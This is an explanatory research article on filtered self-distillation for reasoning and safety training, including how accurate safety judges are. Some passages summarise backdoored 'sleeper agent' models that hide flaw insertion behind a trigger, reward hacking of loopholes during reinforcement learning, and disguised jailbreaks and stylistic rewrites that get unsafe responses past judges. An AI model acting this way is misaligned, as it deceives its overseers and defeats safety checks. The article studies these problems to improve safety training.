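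In programming, the second round lowered the model's accuracy on new problems while its accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which is the usual sign of overfitting. APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH, and sampling more solutions doesn't add new problems. Safety datasets can have the same weakness if a developer generates many refusals to a small set of harmful prompts.

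Restarting from the original model each round limited the loss of performance on other tasks. ReST-EM, which restarts this way, and ReST, which keeps fine-tuning the latest model, did about equally well on APPS, the programming problems used for training. But ReST did much worse on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Later work has moved towards combining filtering with online reinforcement learning. In *ReST-RL* (2025), the filter selects promising beginnings of solutions, and the model is then trained to write new endings for them. This outperformed GRPO alone on several coding benchmarks.

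### Comparison with human-written solutions

Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions to MATH and APPS beat fine-tuning on human solutions by a wide margin. That comparison favours the method, because the model supplied up to ten solutions per problem and the human datasets usually contain one. For a fairer test, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems with at least one correct model-written solution. They trained one copy of PaLM 2-L on one human solution per problem and another copy on one model-written solution per problem. The model-written solutions still gave better results.

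They attribute this to the model's own solutions being closer to what it would write anyway. This agrees with the theory that, of all distributions that contain only accepted solutions, the filtered one is closest to the original model's. Closeness isn't the only factor, since a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

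The gains also carried over to other tests. After training on MATH, PaLM 2-L improved on GSM8K and outscored every model in the comparison except GPT-4 on a Hungarian school-leaving examination in mathematics. The researchers found no major losses on a set of 23 difficult and varied reasoning tasks. This is encouraging for safety training because the model got better at one skill without getting much worse at others. But all the improvements were in mathematics, programming and similar reasoning, so they don't show that training a model to refuse requests for malware would make it refuse requests for help with fraud.

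### More reliable use of an existing ability

Most of these gains seem to come from a model more consistently using abilities it already had. Singh and colleagues sorted MATH problems by how often PaLM 2-L solved them before fine-tuning. The model improved most on problems it had solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. It improved less on those it had solved less than a quarter of the time, and had little room to improve on the easiest.

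Majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins, gives similar evidence. With 64 attempts per question, PaLM 2-L scored 44.0 per cent on MATH before fine-tuning, compared with 41.9 per cent for a single attempt afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore gave the model much of the reliability of voting in a single attempt. It also raised the voting score to 48.8 per cent, so the model didn't simply learn to give its previous majority answer.

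The trained model also had a higher pass@k (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct) at every *k* the researchers tried, though others dispute whether this holds when *k* is very large. The gap was usually widest for a single attempt.

Reliability matters in safety training too. A model that refuses to write ransomware nine times in ten already has the ability to refuse, but an attacker can ask ten times. The reasoning experiments suggest that the method should work well for making such refusals more reliable. They give much less reason to expect it to work on a request that the model almost always complies with.

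### Filtered and unfiltered data in an agent

These early experiments used short problems. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) tested the filter on long tasks in which a model works as an agent, reading files, editing code and running programs over many steps. It linked up to five related pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers review, into each task. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, then had to carry out the changes in order.

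The judge, also GLM-4.6, compared the agent's code with the code programmers had written for the same change and scored the agent's version from 0 to 1. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received comments and could revise its work up to three times. The researchers discarded attempts that still scored below 0.8. To test this filter, they fine-tuned one copy of GLM-4.6 on unfiltered attempts and another on filtered ones, and they report 1,181 tasks for each.

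| Benchmark | Before training | After training on unfiltered attempts | After training on filtered attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing software problems) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (using many software tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
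| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Unfiltered training halved the average score, and filtering prevented this. But the filtered model scored only 0.016 higher on average than the model before training, and it became worse on two of the five benchmarks. The average gain came entirely from SciCode, and without that benchmark the average fell from 0.491 to 0.485. So in this comparison the filter did far more to prevent damage than to improve the agent. The researchers got a better result with just 239 selected long examples, which raised the average on six benchmarks from 0.441 to 0.475.

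The size of the drop without filtering is surprising, because if a judge accepts everything, the target distribution is the model's own, and perfect training on unlimited samples would change nothing. *daVinci-Agency* attributes the loss to noise in the failed attempts, but the small training set could also have contributed. The researchers also collected the attempts with different agent software than they used for SWE-bench, so the model may have learned habits that didn't suit the test. In the ReST experiments, training on unfiltered translations together with the original human ones raised the score slightly, from 70.9 to 71.9. Unfiltered self-generated data therefore isn't always harmful, but a developer can't assume it is harmless just because the model produced it.

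### What the reasoning tasks provided

Safety training often lacks the fair rate of initial success that these experiments relied on. GPT-2, a smaller and older model than GPT-J, produced too few correct answers for STaR to get started, even on addition. GPT-J started at 3.1 per cent accuracy on GSM8K and improved enough to continue, but after 36 rounds it was still training on only a quarter of the problems. Harmful requests that a chat model hardly ever refuses present a similar difficulty, because few of the model's responses are refusals it can learn from.

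Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) also needs answers that a developer can check. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes RFT as widely used in mathematics because the filter depends on known correct answers. There is no answer key for a question like how much detail a model should give a worried parent about drug overdoses. A safety judge is therefore more like the reward model in the translation experiments, whose scores kept rising after human ratings stopped improving.

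Even a reliable answer key may be of little use when there are only two possible answers. Zelikman and colleagues warned that yes-or-no tasks would fill the training set with poor reasoning, since half of all guesses are right. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used STaR on such a task, training Llama 3.1 8B to reason about two chat responses and pick the better one. They kept the reasoning that led to the right choice. Accuracy was 67.8 per cent before training and 67.4 per cent after.

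The score rose to 73.9 per cent when Mahan and colleagues also used the rejected reasoning, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in other ways, so this doesn't prove that lucky guesses caused the failure. They also tried SFT on reasoning from a model that could see the correct choice, an approach much like STaR's hints. The resulting model matched the DPO model on new examples of the same kind, but did worse than the untrained model on a separate benchmark.

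The decision to refuse or comply is also close to a two-way choice. A judge that checks only whether the model refused a harmful request will accept both a refusal based on a sound understanding of the danger and one triggered by the word "kill" in the request. A model trained on the second kind may refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process.

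## Whether the method can produce behaviour the model does not already show

A developer can only train a model on responses that it has produced, so a response that the model never produces can't enter the training set. People sometimes conclude that the method can't teach a model anything new. That conclusion is too strong, because training on one response also changes the probabilities of others, and because "new" can mean several things:

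- A new response is one that the model would almost never write for a given prompt, such as a refusal of a request it nearly always fulfils.
- A new combination joins steps that the model can already take separately. A model may be able to recognise fraud when someone asks it to, and to write a refusal, without doing both when a user requests a scam email.
- New behaviour on unseen prompts appears in response to requests that weren't in the training set. A model trained to refuse help with fraud might also start refusing help with malware.

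The sampling limit applies most directly to new responses. Researchers disagree about new combinations, mostly on the basis of experiments in mathematics and programming.

### How many samples a rare response takes

For a prompt with acceptance rate *a*, the chance that at least one of N responses is acceptable is

1 − (1 − *a*)^N

| Acceptance rate *a* | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
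| 0.2 | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

When the acceptance rate *a* is small, a developer needs about 3/*a* draws for a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptable response. That is about 3,000 draws at a rate of one in a thousand and 3 million at one in a million. At one in a thousand, the 10 to 30 draws per prompt that Meta usually took for Llama 3 would include an acceptable response between 1 and 3 per cent of the time.

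A large set of prompts makes this less of a problem. If a developer draws ten responses to each of 10,000 harmful prompts, and the acceptance rate *a* is 0.001 for every prompt, about 100 prompts will yield a refusal. Training on those refusals may raise the acceptance rate on the other 9,900, and the next round would then yield more refusals. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on easier prompts can help with harder ones in this way, but that the starting probabilities determine what the model can learn from at first. It also notes that pass@k, averaged over prompts, equals the expected share of prompts with at least one acceptable response in k draws. A developer can therefore estimate before training how many prompts will contribute anything.

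A response missing from a large sample doesn't necessarily have zero probability. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash?*, the softmax that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token, and therefore every finite response, a positive probability. Sampling settings can still rule responses out. With top-p sampling, for example, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 95 per cent.

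*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, and without top-p sampling, that set includes every problem with a solution short enough for the model to write. Wu and colleagues instead ask whether the chance of success exceeds some small threshold, which they test with a fixed number of attempts. By that standard, a behaviour that is out of reach when a developer draws ten responses can be within reach when they draw 10,000.

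### The coverage bound

Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm that can only draw samples from the starting model and look up their probabilities needs many samples when coverage is poor. They score each response by the probability the starting model gives it, and the goal is to train a model that usually gives y*, the response with the highest probability. Finding y* can be hard because a model writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely response.

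They measure coverage with the coefficient

C = the average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x)

Suppose y* has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.0001 on the other half. C is then about 5,000, even though the average probability of y* is about 0.25, because the prompts where y* is unlikely dominate the average that defines C.

Now suppose a developer wants the trained model to give y* more than half the time on all but a share ε of prompts. For the hardest families of models, Huang and colleagues show that the number of samples must be at least proportional to

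C × ln M / (ε² × (1 + ln(C/ε)))

where M is the number of models in the family. SFT on best-of-N responses comes close to this minimum if N grows in proportion to C/ε and the trained model can represent the best-of-N distribution. In the worst case, then, no other algorithm can make much better use of the same kind of samples. A developer can do somewhat better by drawing more responses to the prompts that need them, which reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

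Exploration can avoid the dependence on C. Huang and colleagues analyse a reinforcement-learning algorithm called XPO, which samples from the model as it changes and adds a bonus for exploring. The number of samples it needs depends on a different quantity, roughly a measure of how much the algorithm can infer about untried responses from those it has tried. If the possible models have a helpful structure, this quantity can be much smaller than C. In the worst case it is no smaller, and exploration doesn't help.

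The theorem doesn't apply directly to refusals, because the most likely response to a harmful request may well be compliance. But the arithmetic of sampling gives a similar result for any judge, with 1/*a* in place of 1/p(y* | x). XPO can avoid the bound because it gives a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. Ordinary rejection-sampled self-distillation can sample from an updated model in each round, but it gives no such bonus.

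### What repeated attempts show about reasoning

Most evidence on whether training can produce abilities the starting model lacks comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an answer key or automatic test supplies the reward. Researchers compare pass@k before and after training. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should solve as many problems as the trained model when both get enough attempts.

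*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

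With that many attempts, a model may get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve. The starting model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the trained model to 23 of 25, so luck doesn't explain much of the result, at least on GSM8K. They also found that training on a stronger teacher's responses did expand the range of problems a model could solve, an advantage self-generated data lacks.

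Wu and colleagues checked which questions each model started or stopped solving after training, using thousands of attempts per question in most of their tests. One of the models was ProRL, whose developers had argued in 2025 that unusually long reinforcement learning could let a model solve some problems it previously could not. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

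These totals combine very different results on individual tasks. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL answered 96 per cent of questions correctly with one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and 30 per cent with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4 to 40 per cent. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues report. Reinforcement learning can therefore enable a model to solve some problems that it could not solve in practice before, but in these models the losses outnumbered the gains.

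In a blog post about their own experiments, Yuan, Chen and colleagues object that the starting model catches up only on tasks where it already does well given enough attempts. Such tasks leave little room for new abilities to show. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning corrected a small model's answers to 29 GSM8K questions, all of which the starting model could already solve within 64 attempts. GSM8K contains school mathematics, so this result is weak evidence about harder problems.

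Training may produce new behaviour more readily in agents that search for information. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its starting model did in 16. But 16 attempts is few, since many starting models in the mathematics experiments caught up with their trained versions only after hundreds.

### New combinations of known steps

Artificial tasks let researchers control what a model has learned before training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then solve combinations it had never seen, including those of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's individual operations. The researchers also report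 in a blog post that reinforcement learning on the individual functions alone didn't teach the model to combine them.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), another team got a different result. A model learned through reinforcement learning to solve arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts, but only if earlier SFT had included examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, although it could solve the parts separately.

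Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation that fits both findings: reinforcement learning can teach a combination if and only if the model occasionally produces a complete correct solution during training. Qu tested this on five-digit strings with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations. Qu gave small models different amounts of supervised practice, then trained each with GRPO, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for two of the models.

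| Supervised practice | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after GRPO | Gemma-3-1B, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

The second row is the most informative. Both models could carry out F and G almost perfectly, and neither solved any test problem in 64 attempts before GRPO, but only Gemma improved. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes among 128,000 samples were enough for GRPO to build on.

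Qu uses these results to distinguish three situations. If a model already produces some complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it has the necessary skills but doesn't combine them, it may need examples of combinations first. If it lacks one of the skills, someone has to teach it that skill. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) called the general question unresolved in February, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) called it debated in October. Qu's experiments used small models and artificial problems, but they suggest that part of the disagreement comes from comparing models with different starting abilities.

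### Why filtered fine-tuning may reach less far

The evidence that training mostly amplifies existing solutions should apply to rejection-sampled self-distillation at least as strongly as to reinforcement learning. Both depend on sampling something acceptable, and a developer who runs self-distillation only once never samples from an improved model. The evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations applies less clearly, because Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of the new skills that reinforcement learning did.

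The most direct comparison is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which each symbol stands for one or more strings of other symbols. For example, the model could replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single target symbol. On harder problems, making one replacement at a time took more than the 256 tokens the model was allowed, so it had to merge steps, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

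One copy of the model was trained with GRPO and another with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), on the same prompts and with fresh samples throughout. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

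RFT produced some valid merged steps, so filtered fine-tuning isn't limited to exact copies of old solutions. But it also produced many invalid ones. The judge checked only the format and the final symbol, so a response with a mistake could pass. RFT then trained the model on the whole response, including the mistake.

GRPO also learns from the failures. For any feature of a response, such as a particular invalid step, its update is roughly proportional to

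(share of successful responses with the feature) − (share of failed responses with the feature)

Suppose two of eight responses to a prompt succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the two successes (50 per cent) and five of the six failures (83 per cent). GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failures. RFT trains only on the successes, so it reinforces the step as part of a good solution. Both algorithms generated plenty of new steps in this experiment, so the difference between them came from how well each sorted useful steps from useless ones.

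Abdulsalam and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, to simplify logic circuits. At four levels too hard for step-by-step solutions, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems per level within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine test circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required. This is new behaviour on unseen problems, although the shortcut resembled ones it had learned.

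SFT can go further if the developer assembles training examples from smaller pieces. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models solve parts of a problem, joined the answers with a fixed rule, and trained the models to solve the whole problem directly, then repeated the process on larger problems. One model went from navigating a single room to finding routes through up to 13 connected rooms, and another went from adding numbers of 3 to 7 digits to adding numbers of up to 23 digits. Training on the models' own direct answers to the larger problems produced little or no improvement on either task.

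One limit of this approach is that errors in the parts accumulate. Models that solved single rooms 99.4 per cent of the time averaged 80.9 per cent on larger grids, but models that started at 79.9 per cent reached only 19.4 per cent. The rule for joining answers can also be wrong, as when adding blocks of digits separately loses a carry between them. Finally, the assembled answers may never include certain patterns. In a task about finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, the models failed almost completely when a run crossed the join and was at least three symbols longer than any in the parts.

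Constitutional AI's revision stage is a rough counterpart in safety training, because it builds an acceptable answer from steps the model can take separately.

### Steering prompts as a partial escape

Most chat models can write a refusal and recognise an obviously harmful request. In Qu's terms, their problem is often that they don't combine the two. A steering prompt connects them by telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse.

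Lee and colleagues tested how much steering contributes in THINKSAFE. They scored each model by averaging its rates of harmful responses on three benchmarks and its rate of over-refusal on a fourth, so lower scores are better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6 per cent before safety training, 21.3 per cent after training on filtered samples drawn without steering, and 4.5 per cent after training on filtered samples drawn with steering.

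With steering, the rate of harmful responses fell from 35 to 9 per cent on HarmBench and from 38 to 7 per cent on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests. Over-refusal rose from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. Llama Guard both filtered the training data and scored the harmfulness benchmarks, so the results partly measure agreement with Llama Guard. This overlap applies to both versions and is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

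However, the version without steering used an unusually strict filter. Lee and colleagues drew five responses to each prompt, kept the prompt only if the judge accepted all five, and then picked one of the five at random. If the judge accepts a response with probability *a*, this rule keeps a prompt with probability *a*^5. Keeping every prompt with at least one acceptable response would raise that probability to 1 − (1 − *a*)^5.

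| Acceptance rate *a* | Kept if all five responses pass | Kept if at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 67% |

A prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.9 is over 1,800 times as likely to enter the training set as one with a rate of 0.2 under the harsh rule, but only about 1.5 times as likely under the looser rule. The unsteered version therefore trained mostly on prompts that the model already handled safely, where the filtered distribution is close to the original, which helps explain why it achieved little. The small rise from 19.6 to 21.3 per cent could be chance, because the researchers sampled only one response to each prompt on the harmfulness benchmarks.

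The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method fails without steering. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to about 65 per cent of HarmBench requests. If its acceptance rates on the training prompts were similar, keeping every acceptable response would have produced many refusals to train on. Comparing THINKSAFE with an unsteered version that keeps every acceptable response would give a much better estimate of what steering adds.

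Steering works because a language model's response distribution depends on the prompt. A refusal with a probability of 0.001 after the request alone might have a probability of 0.9 once the instruction is added, so one draw would usually be enough instead of thousands. However, training still has to raise the refusal's probability from 0.001 when the instruction is absent.

The instruction also brings in information from outside the model, as STaR's answer hints do. The developer has already decided which prompts are harmful, so the model can generate the examples without judging this itself. After training, it has to make that judgement about users' requests, which carry no such label.

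The method only works if the model has some safety knowledge to draw on. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning models often retain such knowledge but comply anyway because they strongly tend to follow instructions. They caution that models with no safety training may lack it. The gains varied between models of similar size. Steering halved the average for Qwen3-1.7B, from 35.3 to 17.4 per cent, but lowered it only from 50.2 to 42.2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. A lack of safety knowledge in the DeepSeek model could explain this, but the two models differ in many other ways.

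The reasoning that leads to a refusal seems to contain part of this knowledge. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training examples and left only the refusals, the average for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 19.1 to 33.7 per cent. But the same change slightly improved safety in the smallest Qwen3 model.

A steering prompt is also less useful when the developer can't state the right behaviour in advance, as with questions about drug overdoses. If the model has never learned to judge how much detail to give, telling it to be careful may only produce vague warnings like those Meta saw with Llama 2.

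### Behaviour that the training prompts never trigger

The sampling limit also affects the removal of bad behaviour. If a model behaves well on every training prompt, the judge accepts every response and the filter has no effect, even if the model would behave badly on other prompts.

Very rare bad behaviour is also hard to remove with this method. Suppose a model gives a dangerous response one time in 10,000, and the developer draws eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts. About eight of the 80,000 samples will be dangerous. Even if the judge catches every one, removing them changes only 0.01 per cent of the data. The trained model could therefore still give dangerous responses at close to the original rate.

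*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, studied hidden behaviour by training models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Later safety training, including SFT and reinforcement learning, often failed to remove this behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to notice.

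The researchers inserted the trigger deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could predict from these models' internal activations when they were about to misbehave. That can help a developer detect the problem, but it doesn't give the method any bad responses to filter out.

Behaviour that is too rare for filtering to affect can still become common in later reinforcement learning. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack* across 325 training runs on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. They recorded when at least half of a model's responses exploited a loophole to earn reward without doing the task properly. Some models that rarely did this at first soon did it most of the time, while others with higher starting rates took longer. The order of the training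 problems and the learning rate affected the timing. Models also reached the halfway mark sooner when they drew more responses per problem, probably because a rare exploit then had more chances to appear and earn a reward.

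## What happens when the judge is wrong

The formulas so far assume that every response the judge accepts is safe. Real safety judges accept some unsafe responses and reject some safe ones, and SFT gives a wrongly accepted response the same weight as any other example. If the model misbehaves often enough, even a fairly accurate judge will accept more unsafe responses than safe ones.

### How many unsafe examples get through

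Let s be the share of a model's responses to a prompt that are safe. The judge accepts safe responses at a rate t and unsafe ones at a rate f, its false-acceptance rate. Of all the samples, a share s·t is then both safe and accepted, and a share (1 − s)f is unsafe and accepted. The acceptance rate *a* is the sum of the two, and the unsafe share of the accepted set is

(1 − s)f / (s·t + (1 − s)f)

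The table applies this to a judge that accepts 95 per cent of safe responses and 5 per cent of unsafe ones.

| Safe share of samples, s | Acceptance rate *a* | Unsafe share of accepted set |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 72% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but its mistakes do the most damage on the prompts where the model most needs training. With a perfect judge, a prompt that the model never refuses drops out of the training set. For the same prompt, this judge accepts at least one of eight responses 34 per cent of the time, and every response it accepts is unsafe.

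A developer who knows t and f can calculate the safe share s from the acceptance rate *a*, since s = (*a* − f)/(t − f). When *a* is close to f, a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. At an acceptance rate of 6.8 per cent, the formula gives a safe share of 2 per cent if f is 5 per cent, but only 0.9 per cent if f is 6 per cent.

The share of unsafe responses in the training set also depends on how the developer assembles it. Suppose the model responds safely 90 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 2 per cent of the time on the other half, and the developer draws eight responses to each prompt. If the developer pools every accepted response, about 6 per cent of the training set is unsafe. If they keep one accepted response per prompt, 22 per cent is unsafe, because this gives more weight to the hard prompts and therefore to the judge's mistakes.

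If a judge accepts a fraction f of unsafe responses and a fraction t of safe ones, filtering multiplies the ratio of unsafe to safe responses by f/t. Halving f halves that ratio, while raising t from 0.95 to 1 lowers it by only 5 per cent. If f is greater than t, filtering increases the proportion of unsafe responses in the data.

### Random and systematic mistakes over several rounds

A developer might hope that another round would remove the unsafe responses that slipped through. If training reproduces the accepted distribution exactly each time, a response's weight after k rounds is

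(starting probability) × (chance that the judge accepts it)^k

A response's new probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's responses are safe at the start, 79 per cent are plainly unsafe, and 1 per cent are unsafe in a way the judge never detects.

| Response | Chance of acceptance | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
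| Safe | 95% | 20% | 79.3% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Plainly unsafe | 5% | 79% | 16.5% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Unsafe, always accepted | 100% | 1% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.5% |

Plainly unsafe responses nearly vanish because they have to pass the judge again in every round. Unsafe responses that the judge never detects become five times as common in two rounds, mostly because so much probability shifts away from the plainly unsafe ones. After that their share grows slowly, since the judge accepts them only slightly more often than safe responses. It would reach 7.7 per cent after ten rounds, and they would need almost 60 rounds to outnumber the safe responses. With only a few rounds, the danger is that some unsafe responses remain that further filtering can't remove.

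The judge's figures would not show these remaining unsafe responses. After two rounds, it would reject 5.7 per cent of the model's responses. Five in six of those would be safe, and none would be of the kind it always misses.

Two judges with the same error rates can therefore have different effects. Suppose each accepts 5 per cent of unsafe responses, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other always gives the same verdict on the same response. If 20 per cent of the initial samples are safe, 17 per cent of the accepted responses are unsafe after one round with either judge. After two rounds, the unsafe share falls to 1 per cent with random mistakes but stays at 17 per cent with fixed ones.

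These calculations treat each response separately, but a trained model also learns patterns that many responses share. A judge's mistakes are therefore systematic in practice if they tend to occur with something the model can learn, such as a writing style. STaR's answer key, for example, always accepted bad reasoning that ended in the right answer.

### Measured error rates

Published error rates for safety judges range from 2 per cent to over 70 per cent, depending on the judge and the test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) compared four open judges on 100 human-labelled responses, half of them unsafe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of a group of AI judges on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested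 seven judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese prompts disguised with techniques such as role-play, encoding and acrostics.

The last column of the table shows the contamination that would remain after filtering by each judge if 80 per cent of the samples were unsafe, calculated with the contamination formula.

| Judge | Test | Unsafe responses accepted | Safe responses rejected | Unsafe share after filtering |
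|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Eiras and colleagues | 2% | 12% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Eiras and colleagues | 4% | 12% | 15% |
| HarmBench classifier | Eiras and colleagues | 12% | 22% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma | Eiras and colleagues | 50% | 10% | 69% |
| MLCommons judges | Maple and colleagues | 16% | 38% | 51% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Yang and colleagues | 36% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yang and colleagues | 57% | 8% | 71% |
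| WildGuard | Yang and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 76% |
| PolyGuard | Yang and colleagues | 57% | 69% | 88% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge in the small English test and removed almost nothing useful in the Chinese test. PolyGuard accepted a larger share of the unsafe responses than of the safe ones, so filtering with it would raise the share of unsafe responses from 80 to 88 per cent.

These figures aren't directly comparable. WildGuard's 2 per cent in the small test is a single mistake in 50 unsafe responses. In the Chinese test, AI models produced most of the reference labels and three experts checked samples. The labels followed a company's internal safety policy, so some of the measured errors may be disagreements about the policy. The judges did much better on the undisguised Chinese prompts. In 40 of 49 combinations of judge and topic, they disagreed with the reference label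 less than 8 per cent of the time.

The harder tests are still relevant, because a developer who wants a model to resist jailbreaks has to sample and judge its responses to them. Maple and colleagues had also tuned their judges to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which led the judges to reject more than a third of the safe ones. The judges still missed 16 per cent of the unsafe responses.

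### Mistakes that depend on style

Several judges respond to features that have nothing to do with safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 language models to choose the safer of two responses that were identical except that one began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." In one example, the requested tweets about chemtrails followed the apology. The right answer was always a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the apologetic version's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points.

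The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different models, as they would in ordinary use. Adding the apology then changed a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But a developer who ranks samples with a judge like GPT-4 Turbo could end up training a model to apologise and then comply.

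Eiras and colleagues tested style more directly by having a language model rewrite responses as stories. A human annotator's labels for the stories agreed with the original labels, but the HarmBench classifier's false-acceptance rate rose from 12 to 36 per cent and WildGuard's from 2 to 12 per cent. Llama Guard 3 was barely affected. At the HarmBench classifier's rates, each round of training would triple the ratio of unsafe stories to unsafe responses in the original style.

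Much of this error is repeatable. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran the same comparisons, no judge changed its answer on more than 5.7 per cent of them. But every judge disagreed with the majority of human raters on at least 29 per cent. Some of that disagreement is due to mistakes by the human raters. Most of it would recur if a developer asked the same judge again, so more rounds with that judge wouldn't remove it.

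Mistaken rejections can also change a model's behaviour. Suppose a judge accepts 99 per cent of curt refusals but only 70 per cent of careful ones, because the careful ones describe the danger. If careful refusals make up 25 per cent of refusals at first, they fall to 19 per cent after one round and 11 per cent after three. The model would become less helpful, even though all the rejected responses were safe.

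A developer can try to correct such habits by giving the judge a more detailed policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges this way in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They found that the judges can learn from new information but rarely change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicts with what they already treat as safe. A company whose rules on, say, medical advice differ from the usual ones can't assume that its judge will apply them.

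### Selecting the highest score

Best-of-N selection makes some judge errors worse because it keeps the highest-scoring response. Suppose one response in 1,000 to each prompt is unsafe but scores higher than any safe response. Best-of-N would add such a response to the training set for about 1 per cent of prompts with 10 draws, and 63 per cent with 1,000. However many samples the developer drew, a yes-or-no filter that wrongly accepted the same response would only multiply its probability by 1/*a*, where *a* is the share of responses the filter accepts.

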